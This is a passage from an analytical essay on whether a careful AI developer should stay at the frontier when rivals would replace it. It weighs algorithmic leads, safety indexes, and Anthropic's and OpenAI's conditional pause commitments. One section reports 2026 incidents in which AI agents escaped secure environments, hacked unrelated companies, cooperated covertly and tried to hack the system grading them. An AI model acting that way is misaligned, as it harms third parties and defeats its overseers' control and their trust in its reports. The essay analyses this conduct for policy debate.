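Larks and Shulman were discussing a pause by a whole country. If only one company pauses, its followers can turn to another leader. For example, if Anthropic stopped, a Chinese developer could keep training its models on OpenAI's outputs. Followers can therefore depend heavily on the leaders as a group but very little on any one of them. The objection that losing one leader would slow everyone was stronger in 2023, when GPT-4 was the sole leading model, than it is when two or more companies are level.

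### How long a lead in algorithms lasts

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computing power. If most progress comes from algorithms, most of a leader's advantage is knowledge, which rivals can copy or rediscover far faster than they can build a chip industry.

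Kaplan also wrote that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If chips run at 40% of their peak speed, a site with the estimated capacity of Huawei's in Inner Mongolia could perform 10^26 operations in about five weeks. A Chinese developer with the whole site to itself would have enough hardware for the final training of such a model. It would still need Anthropic's methods and data, and computing power for the many experiments before the final run. Kaplan nonetheless thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research.

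If a leading developer pauses, its rivals can make up for having less computing power by improving their algorithms. Suppose the leader pauses with ten times the computing power of a follower, and both start with equally good algorithms. If improvements to the follower's algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability sixfold each year, the follower catches up in about 15 months. It takes about 25 months if the need falls threefold a year, and about nine if it falls twentyfold. These rates are illustrative. The faster algorithms improve, the less time a leader can pause without losing its lead, provided that they keep improving without the leader's help.

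That condition may fail if the leaders do most of the research and keep it secret. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Any company has commercial reasons to keep secrets, but the redactions suggest that Anthropic thinks it knows useful things that some of its rivals don't. A follower without access to such knowledge would be slower than the figures above assume.

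Some methods are also of little use to a follower with little hardware. Davidson (2026) describes improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*. In his hypothetical example, a new model design increases efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer that can afford only small runs would gain little by copying the design, and might not notice its value in small experiments.

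Secrecy and scale protect the United States' lead over China better than they protect one American company's lead over another. American rivals have the hardware to use large-scale methods. Leads among the top companies have been short since GPT-4, so whatever secrets they keep from one another have not stopped rivals from catching up quickly.

### Whether voluntary standards favor the reckless

Some advocates of AI regulation apply similar reasoning to the whole field, which may be called the selection argument. Developers with higher safety standards move more slowly, because testing takes time and they have to go back and find the fault when a test fails. Without a law, only cautious developers adopt the new safeguards that researchers propose, so reckless developers pull ahead. Their better models attract more investment and do more to speed up their research, which widens the gap. The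 typical leader is then more reckless than if nobody had proposed the safeguards, even though every developer that adopted one became safer.

A less careful developer can take the lead with only a small advantage in speed. If two developers start level and one spends a tenth of its time on tests that the other skips, the careful one will be three months behind after two and a half years. No lead since GPT-4's has been much longer than that. A standard that can't be met would delay the careful developer indefinitely.

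The record so far does not show this pattern. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, was level with OpenAI at the top of Epoch AI's index in mid-2026, while xAI had fallen back. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the company chose sacrifices it could survive, which is weak evidence about the effects of a standard that nobody can meet. The selection argument also counts against relying on developers to adopt standards voluntarily, and its advocates conclude that governments should enforce them.

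Matthew Barnett, commenting on Sharpe's essay, argued that AI companies race because they disagree about how large the risks and benefits are. He denied that they face the usual coordination problem, in which each gains by cheating and others bear the harm, because extinction would kill the engineers and investors too, and the benefits of AI would spread well beyond the company that built it. This probably understates the private rewards, since the winner would gain money and power that the losers would not, while its staff would bear only a tiny part of the harm. But if Barnett is even partly right, a voluntary standard will stop only the developers who think the risk is high. Those who go on building will be the ones with the lowest estimates, including anyone who has badly underestimated the danger.

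Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argue that reckless companies can be competent enough to reach the frontier, because "corner-cutting is often competitive". They make this case in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, part of the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing's managers played down a known flaw in the flight controls of the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies were, and still are, giants in very competitive industries. Their example from AI is xAI, which won a contract from the US Department of Defense in July 2025 while its chatbot was calling itself Adolf Hitler.

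Volkswagen and Boeing were already giants when they cut these corners, so they are better evidence that a careless company can survive than that carelessness helps it win. The contract doesn't show that xAI was at the frontier either, given how far Grok trailed the following spring. Still, the examples are enough to refute the hopeful reply, which holds only if companies that are careless about safety are also poor at engineering in general. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give little importance to which developer replaces another. They call the more cautious AI companies reckless too, and don't think any team could build a superintelligence with today's methods without causing a catastrophe.

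### Whether anyone has to build it

Some critics reject even the weaker claim that someone will build advanced AI eventually. Sharpe argues that technology results from human choices and that people have sometimes chosen to hold back, as with biological weapons, nuclear testing and human cloning. He concedes that the comparisons are imperfect. It would be harder to verify that nobody was building AGI, and the incentives to build it are stronger, with investors and companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI in 2025 alone.

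Examples like these show that a technology's eventual development isn't inevitable, and they are evidence that a general halt is possible. But governments or whole professions held back together in these cases, so they don't show that rivals would stop because one company did. They offer little evidence about q in the inequality, which is how much one developer's exit would add to the chances of a general halt. Meanwhile, the United States and China keep racing even as both express concern about the risks, according to Associated Press' *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026).

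Sharpe wants people to agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a global pause. He considers an immediate pause infeasible for now and not quite warranted yet. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied that campaigners who call a moratorium unrealistic help to make it so. Shulman answered that campaigners should ask for an agreement between states. He supports treaties to cut nuclear arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying all its weapons at once and leaving itself open to extortion by Russia and China. He also warned against intermediate goals that make success slightly more likely and failure much worse.

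Elmore's point also applies to the replacement premise. As long as each leading company cites the others as its reason to continue, the premise is true of each of them, but it would be false if they all stopped.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Its rivals would presumably continue, so he seems to accept that, at some level of danger, a company should stop even if others will take its place.

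## Does it help if a more careful developer that falls short stays in the race?

If rivals will reach the frontier anyway, a careful developer that misses the standard can justify staying only if its care makes a catastrophe noticeably less likely, and by enough to outweigh the harm it does by speeding everyone up. People who disagree about this often make different assumptions about how care affects risk.

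### Two pictures of risk

On the graded view, each precaution lowers the risk somewhat, even if the developer never meets the standard. Amodei and Karnofsky both hold this view. Amodei denies that AI carries fixed odds of disaster and believes that people can make the risks very small, though never zero, with the right choices. Karnofsky wants companies to get as much risk reduction as they can for each unit of commercial pain, and he rejects the idea that developers must either do dramatically better than anyone now plans to or face almost certain disaster.

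On the threshold picture, a developer that falls short of the standard almost certainly fails. Yudkowsky calls this the "logistic success curve", a phrase from the title of his dialogue about Mr. Topaz. A logistic curve is a stretched S, steep in the middle and nearly flat at the bottom and top.

Suppose that a project with no precautions has odds of success of 1 to 1,024, and that each precaution doubles those odds. Five precautions raise the chance of success from 0.1% to 3%, ten raise it to 50%, and fifteen raise it to 97%. A developer that takes five precautions has worked much harder than one that takes none, but both will almost certainly fail. Five more precautions would raise the more careful developer's chance by 47 percentage points.

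The two sides could therefore accept the same curve and disagree only about where today's developers are on it. Amodei writes as if they were on the steep part, where a little more care matters a great deal, while Yudkowsky puts them near the bottom.

Yudkowsky's side can argue that closing nine out of ten gaps in a developer's precautions may achieve very little, because a system that searches for gaps needs only one. Amodei's side can reply that many failures come from ordinary mistakes, which developers can find and correct. Both may be right, but about different systems. Mowshowitz (2026), an AI newsletter writer and one of Anthropic's more persistent critics, accepts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models in practice. He is much more pessimistic about superintelligence.

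### Whether the standard is necessary

The threshold picture suggests a quick reply to the argument about ceding the frontier. If the standard is necessary to avoid disaster, a developer that misses it will fail almost as surely as a careless one, so leaving the field to careless developers adds little risk. If a developer can miss the standard and still probably avoid disaster, the standard was too strict.

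The first half of this reply is sound. As in the third worked case above, a careful developer would then do most good by making a general halt more likely. Soares shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, and this is close to what he asks of Anthropic. Writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he says he is not confident whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he is confident that anyone who does this must do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He doesn't think Amodei is doing so, and complains that Amodei changed the subject when an interviewer asked in September whether AI could kill all humans.

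The second half doesn't necessarily follow, because developers that fall short of a standard can still differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose the standard limits the risk to 1%, the careful developer would run a risk of 15%, and its likely replacement would run one of 30%. If society could make every developer wait, it would be right to refuse the 15% risk, but if it couldn't, it would still much prefer 15% to 30%. The same standard can therefore be reasonable if every developer follows it but harmful if only one does. The argument about ceding the frontier is strongest in the latter case.

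Most people in the dispute seem to hold views in this middle ground. Fortune (2026) cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced systems. The survey is old, and these answers don't measure how much respondents thought the risk depended on who built the system. But they are far from the near-certainty that the threshold picture implies.

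Someone who is unsure which picture is right should still take the threshold picture seriously. If the first worked case above included a 50% chance that every developer fails, however careful it is, the gap between the developers would halve and the break-even chance of a halt would fall from 20% to about 3%.

### How much developers differ

The most detailed recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. They relied mainly on public documents and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

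| Developer | Overall score | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's strategy for preventing extinction-level disasters, its research on the problem and its controls on its own systems. No company scored above a D+, and panelists called the industry's efforts in this area "entirely inadequate".

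The index has weaknesses as a measure of risk. The four companies with the lowest overall scores are the four that did not answer the survey, so some of the gap may reflect how little they disclose. The institute could not verify what companies told it, and it could not grade how well they protect model weights because they rarely publish this. The institute also has a position in the dispute. It organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, and one of the index's indicators is whether a company's leaders endorsed the October 2025 Superintelligence Statement. That statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely, which is the kind of strict standard in dispute.

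Even if the grades are accurate, people who defend the difference premise need to compare Anthropic with OpenAI, which is more likely than xAI to replace it. Anthropic leads xAI by 2.01 points but OpenAI by only 0.38.

Tests of the models themselves also show differences, but they don't always rank the companies in the same order. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood the testers' attacks, but those on Google's and xAI's models did not. Google evidently had a weakness that its good overall grade didn't show. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave when they act on their own, with open-weight models doing worst. Open-weight models come mostly from developers behind the frontier, so this result also suggests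 that the leaders resemble one another more than they resemble their followers.

Some of Anthropic's critics think it is more careful than OpenAI. CA23, a pseudonymous writer who considers Anthropic's strategy deeply flawed, grants that its models are "obviously less prosaically misaligned than OpenAI's", meaning they depart less from their developer's intentions in everyday ways. This is some evidence for the difference premise, since it comes from a critic. But it doesn't show that good everyday behavior would continue in a superintelligent system, which is what people with the threshold picture doubt most.

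A careful developer might also do better by using its lead to make a dangerous system safer before continuing. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes this as Anthropic's apparent plan. The company would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead for safety research. But the paper predicts that the lead will be less than a month. A developer that has time for only a month of extra care may end up little safer than a rival that takes none.

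### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thought an equally misaligned but more capable group could have done catastrophic damage.

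Amodei also acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) confirms that agents from both companies had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. So the two developers with the highest overall grades lost control of their agents within months of each other.

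This doesn't show that the two are equally careful. The incidents differed in severity, and nobody has published how many agents each company was running or for how long, so their failure rates aren't known. Amodei has a reason to describe his own company's incidents as the milder ones, though he had little to gain by mentioning them at all. He also asked every frontier developer, which includes Anthropic, to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. This suggests he isn't confident that Anthropic's greater care had ruled out such an attack.

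Anthropic also described its own incidents too favorably at first. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized the company for telling Congress that the cause was a misconfiguration and not misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. This bears on the difference premise because a company deciding whether to stay in the race has to judge how careful it is, and Anthropic, despite its reputation for candor, at first misjudged or understated a failure.

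In reply to Calvin, Amodei listed costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, including strict filters against help with biological weapons and a delay to its Mythos model. Mowshowitz accepts that they were expensive, but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons. The choices are evidence that Anthropic will accept some expense for the sake of caution, but it is harder to say how much they lower the risk of a catastrophe.

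### The race to the top

Amodei bases his case partly on Anthropic's own models being safer, but he also thinks the company makes its rivals' models safer through what he calls a race to the top. In this kind of competition, one company's safety practices push others to match them. He stresses that the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei describes several ways Anthropic influences the rest of the industry. It publishes its safety methods, which other companies can adopt, and analyses of the risks, which help the public and governments oversee the industry. It also attracts recruits who care about how a company behaves. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in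 the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure.

If rivals copy Anthropic, the gap in care between them will shrink. The small difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades could therefore mean that Anthropic was never much more careful, or that its example has made OpenAI more careful. In the second case, the difference premise would look weak because Anthropic had been a useful influence.

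The evidence that this has happened is thin. Amodei has seen the recruiting effect himself, but he doesn't name the practices or companies involved, so outsiders can't check. Carlsmith's move to Anthropic shows that the company attracts people who worry about AI risk, but not that any rival changed its behavior as a result. According to CA23, Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices, which is another useful concession from a critic.

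The Future of Life Institute's grades show little sign that safety is improving across the field. Between its winter and summer editions, Meta's grade improved, Anthropic's stayed at C+, and xAI's, Z.ai's and DeepSeek's fell. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own. Some cited competitors, so companies can follow one another in weakening precautions as well as in adopting them.

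Recruits also seem more likely to spread practices that a rival can adopt without falling behind. A rival may publish more about its models or test them more thoroughly to win over a few good engineers, but it would need a much stronger reason to stop training its best model. Mowshowitz has a smaller worry that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. This would give other companies a false idea of what good researchers care about, though he thinks the effects are usually good.

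Mowshowitz's main objection is that the "top" Anthropic is racing toward is still woefully inadequate. Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence so that it can lead the race on safety, which encourages others to join both races. That may be worthwhile if careful development can make superintelligence acceptably safe, but if every company is far from what safety requires, the race speeds up and the precautions don't work. Amodei's strategy depends on safety being a matter of degree, so that a more careful developer helps even if it falls short. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to assume this because nothing else could justify what Anthropic does.

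### Leading and accelerating

Amodei concedes a tension in his strategy, because a leading company can do more to raise other developers' standards but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He admits that Anthropic has made mistakes in handling this tension, but believes its record still supports the strategy overall.

Anthropic could try to reduce the tension by staying slightly behind. It could still publish its research, recruit people who care about safety and push for better practices, while putting less pressure on the leaders to speed up. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic had commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better too. A month later he wrote that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully, and Mowshowitz took this as support for giving up the lead. However, a company in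 second place would be less likely to build the decisive system, where its care would matter most.

In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh describes how Anthropic's position on capabilities research changed. He joined the company in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing the letter. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then decided to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable. He believes the founders were sincere, but he was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would make any decision that risked falling behind.

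*Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the letter, describes Zarkesh's argument that Anthropic speeds up its rivals. In Zarkesh's view, Anthropic's advances intensify the race directly, Chinese developers may progress faster through distillation, and the competition may push OpenAI and Google to concentrate on using AI to build better AI. These mechanisms are plausible, but Zarkesh doesn't measure them. The possible effect on OpenAI and Google matters most, because they are the two developers most likely to replace Anthropic, and their systems could become more dangerous as well as arrive sooner.

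Calvin's list of Anthropic's activities includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, an in-house chip design team, and heavy spending on automating AI research. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and came before his call to slow the frontier. His reply may answer the charge of hypocrisy, but ordinary business on this scale is what critics mean by acceleration.

### Founded as the better hands

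OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with people who thought somebody safer should build advanced AI. In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They helped found OpenAI as a non-profit that December. The email became public years later, when Musk sued the company.

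Amodei and several colleagues then left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026), another Chinese report on Zarkesh's letter, says they thought OpenAI paid too little attention to safety. Musk founded xAI in 2023, the year he signed the open letter calling for a pause. He argued that an AI built to seek the truth would be safer than his rivals' systems because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy. By 2026 the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, though xAI had not answered its survey.

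The three foundings show that a founder's confidence that their company is the safer choice is poor evidence that it is. They also show how this reasoning adds competitors. Altman was worried about one company, and within eight years people with similar worries had started three more.

A company founded on distrust of its rivals may also find it hard to revise its opinion of them. Zarkesh worries that Anthropic has an incentive to take a dark view of OpenAI's intentions, because its case for pushing the frontier depends on that view. When OpenAI published data about its training, he thought Anthropic was more likely to see a competitive tactic than a sincere attempt to cooperate. If he is right, Anthropic will tend to overestimate both its own carefulness and the risk from the developer that would replace it, and both errors would bias it toward staying in the race. IT之家 also reports his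 view that a company will struggle to lead by example after alienating the people it hoped to influence.

The history doesn't show how much sooner advanced AI will arrive because of these companies. That depends on what Google would have done without them, and where their researchers and investors would have gone. The history also doesn't show that Anthropic is wrong about itself. The institute ranks Anthropic first of nine, OpenAI second and xAI seventh, so companies founded on much the same argument have turned out very differently.

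It is also a better guide to whether to start such a company than to whether to close one. Stopping now would not undo the acceleration Anthropic has already caused, and OpenAI would still be at the frontier. The decision should depend on how much Anthropic will speed up AI from here on. That could be more than in the past, since Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems, including Anthropic's, were helping to build their successors.

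## What companies' safety policies say about careless rivals

A company that publishes a safety standard has to decide what to do if it cannot meet the standard and its rivals ignore it. The people who designed the first such policies foresaw this problem. In September 2023, ARC Evals (now METR) proposed that AI developers adopt responsible scaling policies ("scaling" means making AI systems more capable). METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it can handle with its current protections, and at what point it would stop until those protections improve.

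Under METR's proposal, the developer of a model that could help people build biological weapons would have to prevent users from getting that help and prevent thieves from taking the weights. A developer that couldn't control users would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff, and one that couldn't protect the weights would have to stop developing models with that ability. For systems that could cause human extinction or automate AI research, METR thought adequate protection might require major scientific advances that would take a long and unpredictable time. It suggested that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely until then. So the first proposal already included a standard that developers might be unable to meet in time.

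METR hoped to satisfy both people who worried about the danger and people who doubted it: development would halt if tests found dangerous capabilities and continue otherwise. This depends on tests that detect danger reliably without constant false alarms, and METR warned that nobody could yet be sure of building them.

### METR's escape clause

METR recognized that its proposal could increase the risk if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved as fast as they could. It therefore suggested an escape clause for some scenarios. A developer could continue past its own limits if it believed that other developers' scaling posed unacceptably high risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive campaigning for regulation.

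The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. It would have to make clear that the danger of catastrophe was immediate and came partly from its own systems. It would also have to keep working with governments on limits for every developer, including itself.

METR thus accepted the argument about ceding the frontier but set a condition for using it. A company that only wanted an excuse to keep its market share would have to tell the authorities that could regulate it that its own work was unsafe. The declaration might also make a general halt more likely, because officials would hear about the danger from a company that stood to lose by admitting it. This is close to the loud public warning that one of the LessWrong critics wanted from any company that keeps building.

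Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea before he joined Anthropic, now thinks the clause relied on overly optimistic assumptions about how clearly tests would reveal danger and how willing governments would be to act. A developer may spend a long time in what he calls a grey zone, unable to show that risk is either low or high, so it couldn't honestly make the declaration. He would still allow careful developers to continue, but would tone down the language about immediate and unacceptable risk. Developers would then find it easier to invoke the clause honestly, but also easier to use it as an excuse.

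### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety policy on 19 September 2023. The policy grouped the required protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which became stricter as models became more capable. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic said it was adopting the measures unilaterally. It said perhaps the most notable part of the policy was its commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its safety procedures fell behind. GovAI also reads the original policy as committing Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

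Anthropic loosened some details over the next two years but kept the promise. In October 2024 it decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stronger protections. It also doubled the interval between full rounds of testing to six months. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which made this last change, still described in its opening a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

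Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* ended that commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem", since the total risk depends on what all developers do. It now separates the plans it expects to carry out regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

For some dangers, Anthropic's plans nearly match its recommendations. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting its own recommendation for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It says much the same about models in a position to sabotage important work.

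The gap is much wider for systems that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic recommends that their developers make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a top-tier state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the models or stealing the weights. Its own plan is to

- fund ambitious and possibly unconventional security research,
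- log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for threats,
- test its models' behavior systematically, and
- become better at finding holes in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

The plan mostly requires Anthropic to work toward the result that the recommendation requires, so Anthropic could do everything in its plan and still be unable to make the argument it recommends.

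### When rivals can oblige Anthropic to wait

Anthropic kept some conditional commitments, which are promises to delay or to meet a standard if rivals are in a specified position or act in a specified way. The table summarizes these commitments from Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Scenario | What would trigger it | What Anthropic would do |
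|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it does |
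| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a significantly better safety measure, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

In each of the two scenarios that can require a delay, one premise of the argument about ceding the frontier is false. If Anthropic is well ahead, the replacement premise is false because nobody else would soon build a comparable system. If all its competitors have contained the risk and Anthropic hasn't, the difference premise is false because Anthropic would be the less careful developer. Anthropic therefore promises to wait only where waiting would not let a more dangerous developer take the lead.

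A delay under the first scenario would probably be short, because the commitment to delay ends when Anthropic loses its lead, whether or not the argument for safety is ready. Since GPT-4, no leading model has stayed ahead for much more than three months. If rivals worked at full speed, Anthropic would be free to drop the standard after about that long, even if the missing safety research took three years. The policy also doesn't define "significant" lead or "soon."

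The scenario in which competitors have strong safety measures applies only if all of them do. If four rivals could build a highly capable model and only three could show that theirs was safe, Anthropic would not be bound by the promise. In mid-2026 Anthropic would have had trouble finding strong evidence of safety for even one rival. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave no company more than a D+ for its efforts to prevent extinction-level disasters.

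General upleveling makes the race to the top a requirement, and it can apply to ordinary models as well as highly capable ones. For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead. If that monitoring proved much better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could match it with the same overhead, Anthropic would have to try, but it could keep training and selling models in the meantime.

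None of these commitments requires a delay when several companies are roughly level and none can show that its models are safe. That was the situation in 2026, and it is usually when people argue that demanding unattainable safety standards cedes the frontier to less careful developers.

Anthropic can still choose to wait. In April 2026 it added that the appendix does not prevent it from holding back models in other circumstances, and that it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) explained on its policy page that this was also true of version 3.0, but readers had pointed out the need for clearer wording. The addition matters as a statement of intent, but it doesn't specify what would trigger a pause, and any company is free to pause. Amodei used that freedom in November to delay training, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,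 calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei described the company's recent steps as voluntary and unilateral.

### What counts as "highly capable"

Under the policy, a model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic has had difficulty defining that threshold. Version 3.0 set it at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April, Anthropic specified that this meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, since some readers might have taken it to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In July, it added that AI would not cross the threshold merely by offsetting a slowdown with other causes.

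Under the current text, Anthropic could cross the threshold in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or the company could observe or expect progress at twice the normal rate, with automation a plausible cause and further acceleration likely. Doubling the rate is a demanding test because gains in AI multiply. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and two years of progress in one would make it 81-fold (9 × 9).

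On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026), who compared the filing with Anthropic's other documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

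It is unclear whether Anthropic now has, or will imminently have, a highly capable model in the sense that Appendix A requires. Even if it does, the commitment for a company in the lead would apply only if Anthropic also had clear evidence that OpenAI and others were not close. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

Outsiders can check only part of this, so a rival would mostly have to take Anthropic's word on whether its promises had come into force. Anthropic's August risk report estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated that the company's figures implied a factor of 1.97 and thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept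 METR from describing some of the forecasts behind the November decision.

### Who decides

Anthropic itself judges whether a scenario in Appendix A applies, and acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure and will have to use its best judgment. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, interprets the policy and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development goes ahead.

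Stricter rules apply when Anthropic uses the argument about ceding the frontier to justify a risky decision. If it finds that the AI industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and defends its own plans partly by arguing that its models add little to that risk, its published risk report must compare its models and protections with its competitors'. The report must also explain the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to help keep it to its mission.

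These rules are the closest thing in Anthropic's policy to METR's escape clause, but they require less. METR wanted a developer to exhaust the alternatives before continuing and to say that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic has to describe the steps it took, and it promises to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. Its rules are firmer in one respect, since they require a public document and name the people who must approve it.

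Outside reviewers have influence but no veto. At least one must examine any risk report that covers a highly capable model and whose public version omits important information. The reviewer sees a nearly complete text and can publicly criticize the reasoning or the redactions. At least 200 employees see the full report. The board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, so the people bound by a commitment can also remove it.

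### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, covers capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm, including biological and chemical ones. When OpenAI announced it in April 2025, the company said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. Critics immediately objected to the provision, Fortune (2025) reported.

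OpenAI's requirements apply until a rival's conduct gives it a reason to relax them, whereas Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations don't bind it until it has strong evidence about its rivals. Companies know little about one another's unreleased models and internal protections, so these defaults will often determine what each must do. If both were equally unsure about their competitors, OpenAI would still have to meet its standard, but Anthropic would not have to meet its recommendations.

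OpenAI's trigger is also easier to observe, because releases are public. But a company may use its most dangerous models internally for months, especially if those models automate AI research. A careless rival could gain a large lead that way without giving OpenAI grounds to invoke the clause. OpenAI would then face the problem the clause was supposed to solve, and might be tempted to rewrite its framework.

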